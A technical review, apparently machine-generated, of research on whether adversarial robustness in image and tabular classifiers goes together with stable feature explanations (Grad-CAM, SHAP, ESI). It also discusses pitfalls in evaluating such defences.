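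On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, SEP lowered ResNet18's accuracy under attack from 67% to about 57% with either sign of $\lambda$. The small network's results on that dataset are suspect because, with adversarial training alone, its accuracy was higher under attack (74%) than on clean images (63%). An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so either the attack was faulty or the figures are wrong. The evidence is cleaner on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where SEP changed accuracy under attack by less than a percentage point.

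The same results contain evidence for a link that the paper's conclusion leaves out. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training without SEP lowered the attack's relative gain in nine of the ten comparisons. For ResNet18, the gain fell from 45–61% to 15–32%, depending on the dataset, but for the small network it fell by only 2 to 6 points. The exception, the small network on CIFAR-10, may be an error, since two of the paper's tables give different final losses for it and one of those losses is identical to the undefended network's.

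### The Karlsruhe experiments

Hahnemann and colleagues come closer to measuring explanation consistency, because they compare a network's explanation map for each attacked image with the same network's map for the clean image. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, which weights the activations in a network's last convolutional layer by their average gradients, combines them, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The networks were ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

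The researchers tested attacks with several goals. One attack changed the label and preserved the explanation, which could hide the attack from an analyst. Another changed the explanation and kept the label, and a third changed both. In some versions, the attacker tried to make the explanation map show a highlighted square. To decide when this had worked, the researchers had seven people judge sample maps, then chose the distance threshold that best matched their judgments.

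They tuned the white-box attacks separately for each defended network and ran them for 500 steps. The number of steps matters more for explanations than for labels. In a preliminary test, accuracy under attack levelled off early, but the planted map kept improving for at least 200 steps.

A short attack would have made the explanations look steadier than they were, and an attack with the wrong objective can do the same. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* reports an example on Adult, a dataset of census records, using a model trained against explanation attacks with a fast single-step method. When the attack maximised the distance between the two maps, the training appeared to help, since the trained model kept 91% of its eight most important features and an untrained one kept 88%. When the attack targeted the ranking of the features, the training proved harmful, since the trained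 model kept only 68% and the untrained one still kept 88%.

The Karlsruhe label attacks had a similar problem. After standard adversarial training, accuracy was 45.5% under the attack that only had to change the label and 35.0% under the attack that also had to preserve the explanation. Any success of the second attack would also count as a success for the first, so the first must have been weaker than it could have been. The table below therefore gives the lowest accuracy under any of the four label-changing attacks.

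| Training | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under label-changing attacks | Square planted, label kept | Average change in map, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 0.329 |
| PGD adversarial training | 76.1% | 35.0% | 0.3% | 0.021 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 31.2% | 0.3% | 0.023 |
| MART | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 0.017 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 0.098 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 38.4% | 0.175 |
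| X-PGD-AT, trained on planted squares | 71.0% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.202 |
| X-TRADES, trained on planted squares | 88.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.040 |

The last column is the mean squared difference between the clean and attacked maps when the attacker tried to change the map as much as possible. PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART are ordinary methods that train only against label attacks. ATEX and CRC are existing defences that use milder, non-adversarial input changes to steady the explanations. The two X- methods are the researchers' extensions, which train on explanation attacks and also penalise changes in the map.

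The ordinary methods protected the explanations well. The attacker could plant a square in almost every map of an undefended network, but in almost no map of an adversarially trained one. The average change in the map fell by a factor of about 14 to 19, far more than the shifts in relative gain in the TRADES experiment. The two studies used different explainers, networks and attacks, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Hahnemann and colleagues don't know why ordinary adversarial training protects explanations.

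All the defences lowered accuracy on clean images, by about 5 to 22 percentage points, and the three ordinary methods lowered it by 12 to 17. They also changed the explanation maps for clean images, with a mean squared difference of about 0.04 between the original and retrained networks' maps. That is roughly twice the change an attacker could still cause after retraining. An analyst would therefore see steadier but somewhat different explanations.

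The attacks labelled "label kept" steered towards the true label rather than the network's original answer, so they also corrected mistakes. After PGD adversarial training, accuracy was 96% under these attacks and 76% on clean images, which means the attack changed the label to the right one for about a fifth of the images. Because explanations tend to change more when the label changes, the figures for the adversarially trained networks probably slightly understate how steady their explanations are.

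The X-TRADES network in the last row shows that steady explanations don't guarantee robust predictions. Its explanations resisted a planted square as well as those of any network in the table, but its accuracy fell to 2.9% under attacks on the label.

X-PGD-AT did worse and failed against the attack it was trained on. Hahnemann and colleagues say their search for good training settings didn't produce satisfactory results in such cases. Their finding that ordinary training often outperforms the dedicated methods may therefore partly reflect poor tuning. However, the dedicated methods also took about six times as long to run.

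### Training on both at once

Chen and colleagues worry that a steady explanation can still point to the wrong part of the image. Their method, explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT), therefore tries to make predictions robust, explanations steady and the highlighted regions sensible. Its loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EGAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{egl}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

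$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The adversarial term penalises changes in both the output and the Grad-CAM map $\Phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \lambda_4\,\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2$$

The third term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{egl}}$, pulls the map towards a reference picture of where the important pixels should be. Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the reference, to avoid paying people to mark these regions. They argue that it captures contrast and the outlines of objects, but it also gives a bright sky more weight than a dark animal in front of it. The last term uses blended pairs of images from the same class. It rewards the right label and a correspondingly blended map, and favours maps with little total attribution.

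Tests with ResNet-50, a larger network, covered eight sets of photographs and used ten steps of projected gradient descent to try to change the predicted labels. EGAT had the highest accuracy under attack on all eight sets, averaging 56%, compared with an average of 25% for the best competing method on each set. Its clean accuracy stayed within three points of ordinary training and was often higher.

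These gains are hard to attribute to the explanation terms, because the KL term is the same one TRADES uses and the main comparison includes no network trained with TRADES or PGD adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues report that removing any of the added terms lowered either robustness or explanation quality, but this does not show how much of the robustness depends on the explanations.

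The explanation scores are mixed as well. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the network's confidence after removing the highlighted region, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only that region, so lower is better. EGAT had the best comprehensiveness on five of the eight sets but the best sufficiency on only one. On one set of wildlife photographs, keeping only the highlighted region lowered EGAT's confidence by 52 points, compared with 15 for ordinary training.

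Neither score compares a clean map with an attacked one, so they can't show whether EGAT made explanations steadier. Because EGAT trains the Grad-CAM maps directly, a better Grad-CAM score could mean the network learned to produce better-looking maps without relying on different pixels. Agreement from an explainer not used in the training loss would be stronger evidence of a real change.

### How far the link can be trusted

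The best-supported finding is that making labels more robust, using defences that train only on labels, also makes explanations steadier. The evidence is clearest for a white-box attacker who makes small changes to each pixel to alter a Grad-CAM map without causing a wrong label. All three ordinary methods in the Karlsruhe experiments worked against that attacker. For gradient × input maps and an attacker who doesn't care about the label, adversarial training usually helped, but sometimes only slightly.

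There is little evidence that the link between robustness and steadier explanations is precise enough to rank defended networks. In the Karlsruhe results, the ordinary method with the highest accuracy under attack also had the steadiest maps, but the comparison covers three methods and the differences between them are small. In the TRADES experiment, raising the strength beyond 0.5 made labels more robust but left the relative gain about the same.

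The clearest exceptions, SEP and X-TRADES, both come from training that acted directly on the explanations. Once a developer has optimised the explanation maps, their steadiness is no longer independent evidence that the labels are robust. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the training loss included an explanation term, and should give steady maps little weight if it did.

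## Can attribution drift expose false robustness in tabular classifiers?

If robust labels and steady explanations usually went together in tabular data too, unsteady explanations might reveal a model that only looks robust. Two 2026 studies by Rajhans and Khawarey come closest to testing this. In the second study, one attack almost never fooled a boosted-tree classifier, although the classifier's explanations drifted. Another attack fooled it easily, and that result, rather than the drift, exposed the false robustness. Rajhans and Khawarey's drift score also can't show how much the explanations changed.

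### The models and attacks

*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* trained small neural networks to recognise phishing websites and malicious network traffic. It attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), and measured SHAP drift on 256 test samples per dataset.

The second study added two more traffic datasets, two kinds of tree model, and three black-box attacks. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, while XGBoost sums the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Among the attacks, ZOO estimates gradients by slightly changing one feature at a time. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label to search for the decision boundary.

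Both studies use the Robustness Index, the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 0.3. With ten equally spaced budgets, numbered 0 to 9, the calculation is

$$RI \approx \frac{1}{9}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Acc}_0 + \text{Acc}_1 + \dots + \text{Acc}_8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Acc}_9\Big).$$

The index should never exceed accuracy on clean data.

### Why ZOO fails on XGBoost

ZOO estimates the slope of the loss for feature $j$ by changing that feature by a small step $h$:

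$$\hat{g}_j = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + h e_j, y) - \mathcal{L}(x, y)}{h}$$

Here $e_j$ is 1 for feature $j$ and 0 for the others. The attack then moves each feature in the direction given by the sign of its estimated slope.

A tree model's output is a step function, like the score in the earlier rounding example, and changes only where a feature crosses a split. If a phishing detector changes its score only when a web address is longer than 60 characters, a tiny change to the length of a 58-character address has no effect, so the estimated slope is zero. This is gradient masking, even though no defence causes it. When nearly all the estimates are close to zero, their signs carry no information, and Rajhans and Khawarey describe the resulting changes as effectively random noise.

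On the phishing data, XGBoost had a clean accuracy of 0.981 and a Robustness Index of 0.980 under ZOO, but only 0.362 under Square Attack. In two further tests on the same data, Rajhans and Khawarey raised the share of features ZOO sampled from 12% to 100% and the number of steps from 20 to 200. XGBoost's index didn't change in either test, and the random forest's fell slightly in both.

The table gives the results for both tree models. ESI is the Explainability Stability Index, the paper's score for drift. A higher ESI is meant to indicate steadier explanations.

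| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | RI, HopSkipJump | ESI, ZOO | ESI, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.287 | 0.230 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 | 0.142 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.068 | 0.155 |
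| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.214 | about 0.105 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 | 0.159 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 | 0.140 | 0.093 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 | 0.056 | 0.176 |

These results come from single runs, with the Robustness Index computed on 300 test samples (120 for HopSkipJump) and ESI on a separate 256. Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the main comparisons with five random seeds. XGBoost's gap between ZOO and Square Attack averaged 0.53 to 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035, so there is little doubt that ZOO badly overstated XGBoost's robustness.

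The random forest deserves more suspicion than it gets in the study. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, point out that random forests are step functions too. Rajhans and Khawarey argue that averaging many trees makes the surface smoother, which may be why ZOO usually works better on forests. But on UNSW-NB15 the forest's index was 0.806 under ZOO and 0.184 under Square Attack, the largest gap in the table.

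Even the Square Attack figures are only upper limits on robustness, because the attack was allowed only 150 queries. The attack in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) needed about 30,000 queries to find small successful changes against boosted trees. White-box attacks can also use the tree structure directly. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) lists one that finds the smallest successful change exactly, and Zhang and colleagues' approximate search can be thousands of times faster.

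The neural networks were also tested with a weak attack. In the first study, PGD seemed to do less damage than FGSM, with an index of 0.76 on the phishing data compared with 0.62. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, even when the budget was 0.3. In the second study, Rajhans and Khawarey tried larger steps, and on UNSW-NB15 the index fell from 0.776 with steps of 0.005 to 0.674 with steps of 0.1, below FGSM's 0.713. They blame PGD's weaker results on the repeated projection back into the budget, but the limit on how far it could move a feature seems a simpler explanation.

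### What ESI measures

Let $\bar{D}(\varepsilon)$ be the mean absolute SHAP drift at budget $\varepsilon$, averaged over samples and features. Then

$$ESI = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\varepsilon)}{\bar{D}(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon.$$

The formula divides drift by its own value at the largest budget, so the size of the drift cancels. If drift grows in a straight line, $\bar{D}(\varepsilon) = k\varepsilon$, the integral gives one half and ESI is 0.5 whatever the value of $k$. Three hypothetical models show the consequence:

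| How drift grows | Drift at the largest budget | ESI |
|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| In a straight line | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reaches its maximum at the smallest non-zero budget | 0.001 | 0.056 |

ESI ranks the last model as the least stable, although the second model's explanations change a thousand times as much. A model whose explanations never change has no ESI at all, because the formula then divides zero by zero. (Rajhans and Khawarey assign an unperturbed input a score of 1.)

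A low ESI therefore means that drift reached most of its final size at small budgets. On the phishing data under ZOO, average drift across the budgets was 89% of its final value for XGBoost and 71% for the random forest. If drift never falls as the budget grows, the lowest possible ESI with ten budgets is 1/18, or 0.056. XGBoost had this score on HIKARI-2021, so its drift there was at or very near its maximum at the smallest non-zero budget.

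Early saturation is plausible for a step function. If many samples lie close to a split, the smallest budget is enough to push them across it, and a larger budget may add little.

Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that ESI describes the shape of the drift curve and is best used within one model. But they recommend it for choosing between models and conclude that XGBoost's explanations are more fragile than the random forest's.

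The comparison is also noisy. Over the five seeds, the random forest's lead in ESI averaged 0.125 on the phishing data (standard deviation 0.087) and 0.025 on NF-ToN-IoT (standard deviation 0.082). It led in all five seeds only on UNSW-NB15.

Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost has a higher ESI than the random forest. Rajhans and Khawarey call this reversal an artefact of the normalisation, since XGBoost's absolute drift was larger but grew more gradually. They're right about the cause, but the same normalisation also produced the scores that favour the random forest, so those scores are open to the same objection.

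### How large was the drift?

To compare two models, a reader would need the drift at each budget in a common unit. One option is to divide it by the total size of the clean attributions:

$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi'_i - \phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

The second study's text gives absolute drift only for HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack. It ranged from 0.063 to 0.101 per feature for XGBoost and from 0.008 to 0.010 for the random forest, about a tenfold difference. But XGBoost's figures are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities.

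SHAP's additivity gives a rough way to interpret these numbers. Attributions sum to the model's output minus its baseline, so if the output moves by $\Delta$ and there are $d$ features, then

$$\bar{D} \ge \frac{|\Delta|}{d}.$$

Summed over HIKARI-2021's 83 features, XGBoost's maximum drift is about 8.4 log-odds, equivalent to going from 98.5% confidence in the right answer to 98.5% confidence in the wrong one. The random forest's maximum is about 0.83 in probability, equivalent to the right answer's probability dropping from 91.5% to 8.5%. The two models may therefore have drifted by similar amounts relative to the range of their outputs. Much of the drift may also just reflect changed predictions, since Square Attack often fooled both models.

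XGBoost's predictions hardly changed under the ZOO attack, so label flips can't explain the drift in its attributions on the phishing data or HIKARI-2021. This is the best evidence in the study that explanations can change while labels stay the same. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that the drift would mislead an analyst, because that depends on how much the explanations changed and whether the top features changed.

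A perturbation can change the model's confidence without changing the predicted label. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for internet-connected devices, controls for this by accepting a perturbation only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence that the traffic is an attack changes by at most 0.05. Any large attribution drift that remains must come mostly from credit moving between features.

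Random noise of the same size would be another useful control. ZOO's changes to XGBoost's inputs were already close to noise, so the resulting ESI may be weak evidence about the effect of a capable attacker. Rajhans and Khawarey partly address this by recomputing ESI under Square Attack, which removes the concern that the attack failed but brings back the label flips.

### Could ESI have warned an evaluator?

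For an evaluator who had run only ZOO, ESI would have to be low where ZOO overstated robustness and higher elsewhere to be a useful warning.

Across the eight rows of the table, lower ESI tends to go with a larger gap between ZOO and Square Attack. The rank correlation is about −0.55, but eight results are too few to rule out chance, and there are large exceptions. The random forest has almost the same ESI on UNSW-NB15 (0.142) as on HIKARI-2021 (0.140), but the gap is 0.62 on the first and 0.16 on the second, so no ESI cutoff would separate the two cases.

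Drift also isn't in itself a sign of false robustness. The linear model from the first section had a drift of 0.9 under an attack that could not have succeeded. A fair test would need models known to be robust, to see whether their drift differs. Such models could be trained. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), attacks had to make far larger changes to fool specially trained boosted trees than to fool ordinary ones.

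On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under ZOO was almost identical to its clean accuracy, so the attack had achieved almost nothing even with its largest budget. An evaluator could have suspected a broken attack from that alone, and running Square Attack confirmed this without computing any explanations.

### Do accuracy loss and drift go together?

Rajhans and Khawarey seem to have changed their conclusions between the studies. They say in the first that robustness and interpretability fail together, but in the second they call them distinct properties and say one can fail without the other.

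The earlier claim rests mainly on a comparison of features within each neural network. The paper reports that features with large loss gradients also tended to have large SHAP drift, but it gives no correlation coefficient. On the phishing data, the features it names as most sensitive, such as insecure forms and the number of dashes, differ from those it names as drifting most, such as the share of external resource links.

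Even a perfect match between drift and loss gradient across features wouldn't show that the two failures coincide. In a linear model attacked with FGSM at budget $\varepsilon$, the drift of feature $i$ is its absolute weight times $\varepsilon$, and its loss gradient is also proportional to that weight. The two would therefore match perfectly even if the attack never changed a label. A larger budget also tends to both lower accuracy and increase drift, so it is unsurprising that the two changes occur together.

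The two claims are compatible because one is about which features matter and the other is about whole models under attack. Neither study reports whether the samples with the most drift were the ones that changed label, a comparison that would test the first claim directly.

### What happened after adversarial training?

Both studies include a defence, but neither measures drift before and after it.

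In the first study, adding FGSM examples to the training data raised the neural network's index on the phishing data from 0.61 to 0.71 under FGSM and from 0.72 to 0.87 under PGD. On UNSW-NB15, the retrained network had a clean accuracy of 0.73 but an index of 0.92 under PGD, so either the attack made the network more accurate or the figures are wrong.

For trees, Rajhans and Khawarey retrained each model with extra examples from Square Attack. XGBoost's index on the phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Under ZOO, however, the index fell from 0.977 to 0.928. An evaluator who had used only ZOO would have concluded that the defence did harm. (It didn't help everywhere: the random forest's index on the phishing data fell from 0.769 to 0.720 under Square Attack.)

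This retrained XGBoost model is the obvious place to look for a link between the two measures, since its robustness to one strong attack had doubled. But the studies give no drift figures for it. They compare attacks and models, and don't show whether a defence makes explanations more stable.

### Other tabular studies

Independent work doesn't fill this gap either. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) measures both attack success and SHAP changes, using seven attacks on four tree-based models and three datasets. For each class, it records the lowest and highest SHAP value of each feature among ordinary training samples. An attacked sample counts as anomalous if any feature's SHAP value falls outside the range for the class the model now predicts.

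This tests whether the explanation looks normal for the new label, not whether it resembles the sample's own clean explanation, so an attack could reorder an explanation completely and still pass. The result also depends on how many samples set the normal range. One dataset has 544 hateful Twitter users and 115 features. If all 544 users set the range, a new, unaltered record could have up to a 2 in 545 chance of falling outside it on each feature, and up to a 42% chance of doing so on at least one. By the same calculation, the chance of at least one anomaly is at most about 2% for the 7,915 patients who died in an intensive-care dataset with 74 features. Itzhakev and colleagues therefore need their comparison with unaltered samples to interpret the anomaly rates. They compare attacks and models, but they don't test a model before and after adding a defence.

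Al-Essa, Qatawneh and colleagues (2026), in *From Hardening to Understanding*, compare explanations before and after adversarial training. They trained neural networks on two intrusion-detection datasets and ranked the features by their importance across each dataset. The top features stayed much the same after training with FGSM or PGD examples. But they report performance on ordinary test data, not accuracy under attack, so we can't tell from the rankings whether a more robust model relied on the same features. Because the rankings describe each model as a whole, two models with identical rankings could also differ in how much an attack changes the explanation of a single record.

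## When does a mismatch between the two measures count against a defence?

If a defence lowers the attack success rate but explanations still change under attack, the mismatch is weak evidence against the defence until an evaluator has ruled out some harmless causes. The evaluator needs to show that the attack changes explanations more than random noise of the same size does, on the same samples, using an explainer that is faithful to the model. Stable explanations need just as much checking, because an explainer, a model or a training method can produce them without making predictions robust.

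### Four possible outcomes

An attack on a predicted label either succeeds or fails, and the explanation either stays much the same or changes. Each of these four combinations has at least two plausible interpretations.

| Outcome | One reading | A rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, explanation stable | The model relied on the same features as before, and they were enough | The attack barely touched the input, or the explainer doesn't track the model |
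| Attack fails, explanation changes | The model fell back on other features, which a better attack could exploit | The attacker changed the feature values but not the model's rule, or the explainer is noisy |
| Attack succeeds, explanation changes | The attack drew the model towards misleading features | The explanation changed because it now explains a different answer |
| Attack succeeds, explanation stable | The attacker disguised the attack | The input was near the decision boundary, and a small change was enough |

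The mismatch that usually makes people doubt a defence is a failed attack that changes the explanation. This can be harmless. In the linear example, the ranking of the features reversed although no attack within the budget could succeed. An evaluator can test whether the change reveals a weakness by aiming a new attack at the features that gained importance. If that attack succeeds, the changed explanation pointed to a real weakness.

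When the attack succeeds, a changed explanation adds little. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, points out that an explanation of "cat" and an explanation of "dog" are explanations of different things. One of the definitions of robust explanations in this dissertation therefore covers only inputs with the same predicted class:

$$\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ F(x) = F(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad d\big(h(x), h(x')\big) \le t$$

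Explanation consistency limits how far apart two explanations can be when the predicted class stays the same. This definition doesn't cover successful attacks, because they change the predicted class. The attacker may also have planted the new explanation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, describes "red-herring" attacks, which manipulate the explanation to cover up a changed prediction. In malware detection, the planted explanation could highlight harmless parts of a malicious program.

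A successful attack counts against the defence whatever the explanation does. If the explanation also stays stable, an analyst can't use it to detect the attack. Noppel reports an attack on undefended CIFAR-10 networks that aimed to change the label while preserving the Grad-CAM map. Accuracy fell to zero, and the maps changed by only 0.001 on average, measured as mean squared difference. When the attacker tried to change the maps as much as possible, accuracy also fell to zero, but the maps changed by 0.339.

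Keeping explanations steady even when the label changes helps an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Forcing the explanation to change with the label would expose that attacker but, as Noppel notes, would help one who wants to distort both the label and the explanation. For successful attacks, then, neither a high nor a low consistency score is clearly better, so evaluators should keep those samples out of the average.

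### Subtracting one score from the other

Expressing the mismatch as a single number, the attack success rate (ASR) minus the mean cosine similarity, can hide large differences in robustness. A system with an ASR of 10% and a similarity of 0.5 gets the same result, −0.4, as one with an ASR of 50% and a similarity of 0.9, although the first stops 90% of attacks and the second stops 50%.

Even the sign of the difference between success rate and explanation consistency depends on the similarity measure. For the failed attack in the linear example, cosine similarity was 0.8 and rank correlation was −1. Because the success rate was zero, subtracting the similarity from it gives −0.8 with cosine similarity and +1 with rank correlation.

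The two measures aren't directly comparable because a success rate counts samples, while average similarity measures how much explanations changed. An evaluator could make them comparable by choosing a cutoff for "changed" and reporting the share of samples with each of the four outcomes, but the cutoff is a judgement call. In the Karlsruhe experiments, the cutoff that best matched the human judges was 0.084 for a planted square but 0.141 for a map that highlighted the right half of the image. Noppel reports that the judges also agreed less about some targets, with agreement of 0.73 for the square but 0.45 for a map highlighting the left half, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

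Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, avoid a cutoff because they consider it subjective. Instead, they report the distances and show an example map at the 95th percentile, so readers can see what a large distance looks like. Reporting the four shares at two or three cutoffs, along with the distribution, would show whether the conclusion depends on the cutoff.

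### When the survivors change

Evaluators often average explanation consistency only over samples whose predictions stay the same under attack, to avoid comparing explanations of different answers. But a defence changes which samples are included, and this alone can raise or lower the average.

Suppose an attack on 1,000 samples leaves 600 with the right label, and their mean consistency is 0.9. A defence saves 200 more, with a mean consistency of 0.5, and the original 600 keep exactly the same scores. The new average is

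$$\frac{600 \times 0.9 + 200 \times 0.5}{800} = 0.8.$$

ASR has fallen from 40% to 20%, and average consistency has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8, although no sample got worse. The lower score for the 200 samples isn't surprising, because the attack used to flip them and probably still disturbs them more than the others.

Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the mean consistency, without and with the defence, of the samples that survive both times. Let $n$ be the mean for the newly saved samples and $q$ their share of all survivors with the defence. If the defence breaks no new samples, the average changes by

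$$(m_1 - m_0) + q\,(n - m_1).$$

The difference $m_1 - m_0$ is the defence's effect on explanations for the same samples, and the rest of the change comes from the newly included samples. In the example, $m_1 - m_0$ is zero and the newly included samples contribute $0.25 \times (0.5 - 0.9) = -0.1$.

The same effect can hide a real decline in consistency. If the original 600 survivors fell to 0.88 and the newly saved 200 scored 0.96, the average would still be 0.9. A harmful change can even look like an improvement in consistency. Suppose 500 of the original survivors score 0.95 and the other 100 score 0.65, which also averages 0.9. If a supposed defence lets the attack succeed on those 100 and saves no others, ASR rises to 50%, but average consistency rises to 0.95.

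The remedy is to compare a fixed set of samples, those that survive with and without the defence, and to report the newly saved ones separately. For the original example, the report would look like this:

| Group | Samples | Consistency without the defence | Consistency with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive both times | 600 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Newly saved | 200 | not comparable | 0.5 |
| Newly broken | 0 | – | – |
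| Broken both times | 200 | not comparable | not comparable |

The set is a fixed list of clean samples, so the evaluator still has to rerun the attack against each system. Repeating the attack on the undefended system would show how many samples switch groups by chance.

This report shows that the defence did not harm the original survivors' explanations, but not whether 0.5 is low for the newly saved samples, which depends on what else could have produced the same score.

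### What to compare a consistency score with

The evaluator should run a random explainer such as LIME twice on each clean input and twice on each attacked one, to measure how much it varies by itself. If the random errors are independent, the correlation between clean and attacked explanations is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{r_{\text{clean}}\, r_{\text{attacked}}},$$

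where $r_{\text{clean}}$ and $r_{\text{attacked}}$ are the correlations between repeated runs on the same input. If both are 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.72 corresponds to a true one of about 0.9. Most of the apparent change would then be noise from the explainer. The evaluator needs these figures for both systems, because a defence that smooths the model's output could also make LIME's results more repeatable.

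The next comparison is between the attack and random noise added to the input. If noise alters explanations about as much as the attack does, the model may be unstable in general, but the attack has not exposed a particular weakness. Suppose a defended model's explanations have a mean similarity of 0.70 under attack. If the figure under noise is 0.72, the attack has little effect beyond that of noise. If it is 0.95, the attack disturbs explanations far more than noise does.

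The noise has to match the attack in size. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by the full budget $\varepsilon$, so a fair comparison moves every feature by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is weaker, with a typical change of only about $0.58\,\varepsilon$. A score that divides out the amount of drift, as ESI does, can't be used for this comparison.

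Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found that random noise can look as strong as a purpose-built attack on explanations. They blame the usual measures, such as top-$k$ overlap, which penalise a highlighted pixel for moving to the next position as heavily as for moving across the image. Their alternative, LENS, counts near misses. One version is

$$\frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k},$$

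where $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the $k$ most important pixels in the clean and attacked images, and $N_w(T_k)$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $T_k$. With $w = 0$, this is ordinary top-$k$ overlap. Kamath and colleagues tested attacks on the explanations of handwritten digits and clothing pictures. Ordinary overlap was near 40%, but allowing a shift of one pixel raised it above 90%. They conclude that the attacks had mostly moved importance to neighbouring pixels.

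However, LENS needs a chance baseline too. Those images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and Kamath and colleagues used $k = 100$. With $w = 1$, each important pixel covers a 3 × 3 square, and 100 well-spaced squares are enough to cover the whole image. Any two maps would then overlap completely. If the 100 pixels instead formed a solid 10 × 10 block away from the edges, the expanded block would cover 144 pixels, and unrelated maps would overlap by about 18% on average. Real maps lie somewhere in between. The evaluator can find the chance level by comparing explanations of unrelated images. (Most tabular features have no neighbours in this sense, so the measure is mainly for images.)

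The size of the images may matter as well. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had steadier explanations on small datasets but lost this advantage on larger ones. The favourable results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to larger datasets.

### Explainers that are steady by construction

Some explanations are steady because they depend too little on the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed "sanity checks" for this problem. One check is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and see whether the saliency maps change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, hardly changed when the upper layers had random weights, whereas maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did.

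If an explainer only traces the edges of objects in an image, its maps will be almost identical before and after a faint attack, whatever the model or defence, because the attack leaves the edges in place. The evaluator can test for this by measuring consistency on a network with random weights. If that network scores about as well as the defended one, a high score isn't evidence about the defence.

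An explainer can also have a setting that trades information for steadiness. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow the model's output along a path from a baseline image to the real one. At each step, they divide the change in output among the $N$ pixels. The weight $w_i$ of pixel $i$ grows with its squared gradient $g_i^2$:

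$$w_i \propto e^{\,g_i^2/\tau}$$

The weights add up to 1, and $\tau$ is an adjustable "temperature". A small $\tau$ concentrates credit on the pixels with the largest gradients. As $\tau$ grows, every weight approaches $1/N$, and every pixel receives the same attribution:

$$\phi_i \to \frac{f(x) - f(\text{baseline})}{N}$$

Two such maps have a cosine similarity of 1 whenever both outputs are on the same side of the baseline output, so they are perfectly consistent even though they are useless for telling pixels apart.

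Myana and colleagues recommend a moderate setting, $\tau = 3$. Their explanations were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, and they ranked pixels about as well as the strongest competitors. An explainer can therefore be more stable without being worse. But an evaluator who switched to this explainer when adding a defence could mistake the explainer's stability for an effect of the defence.

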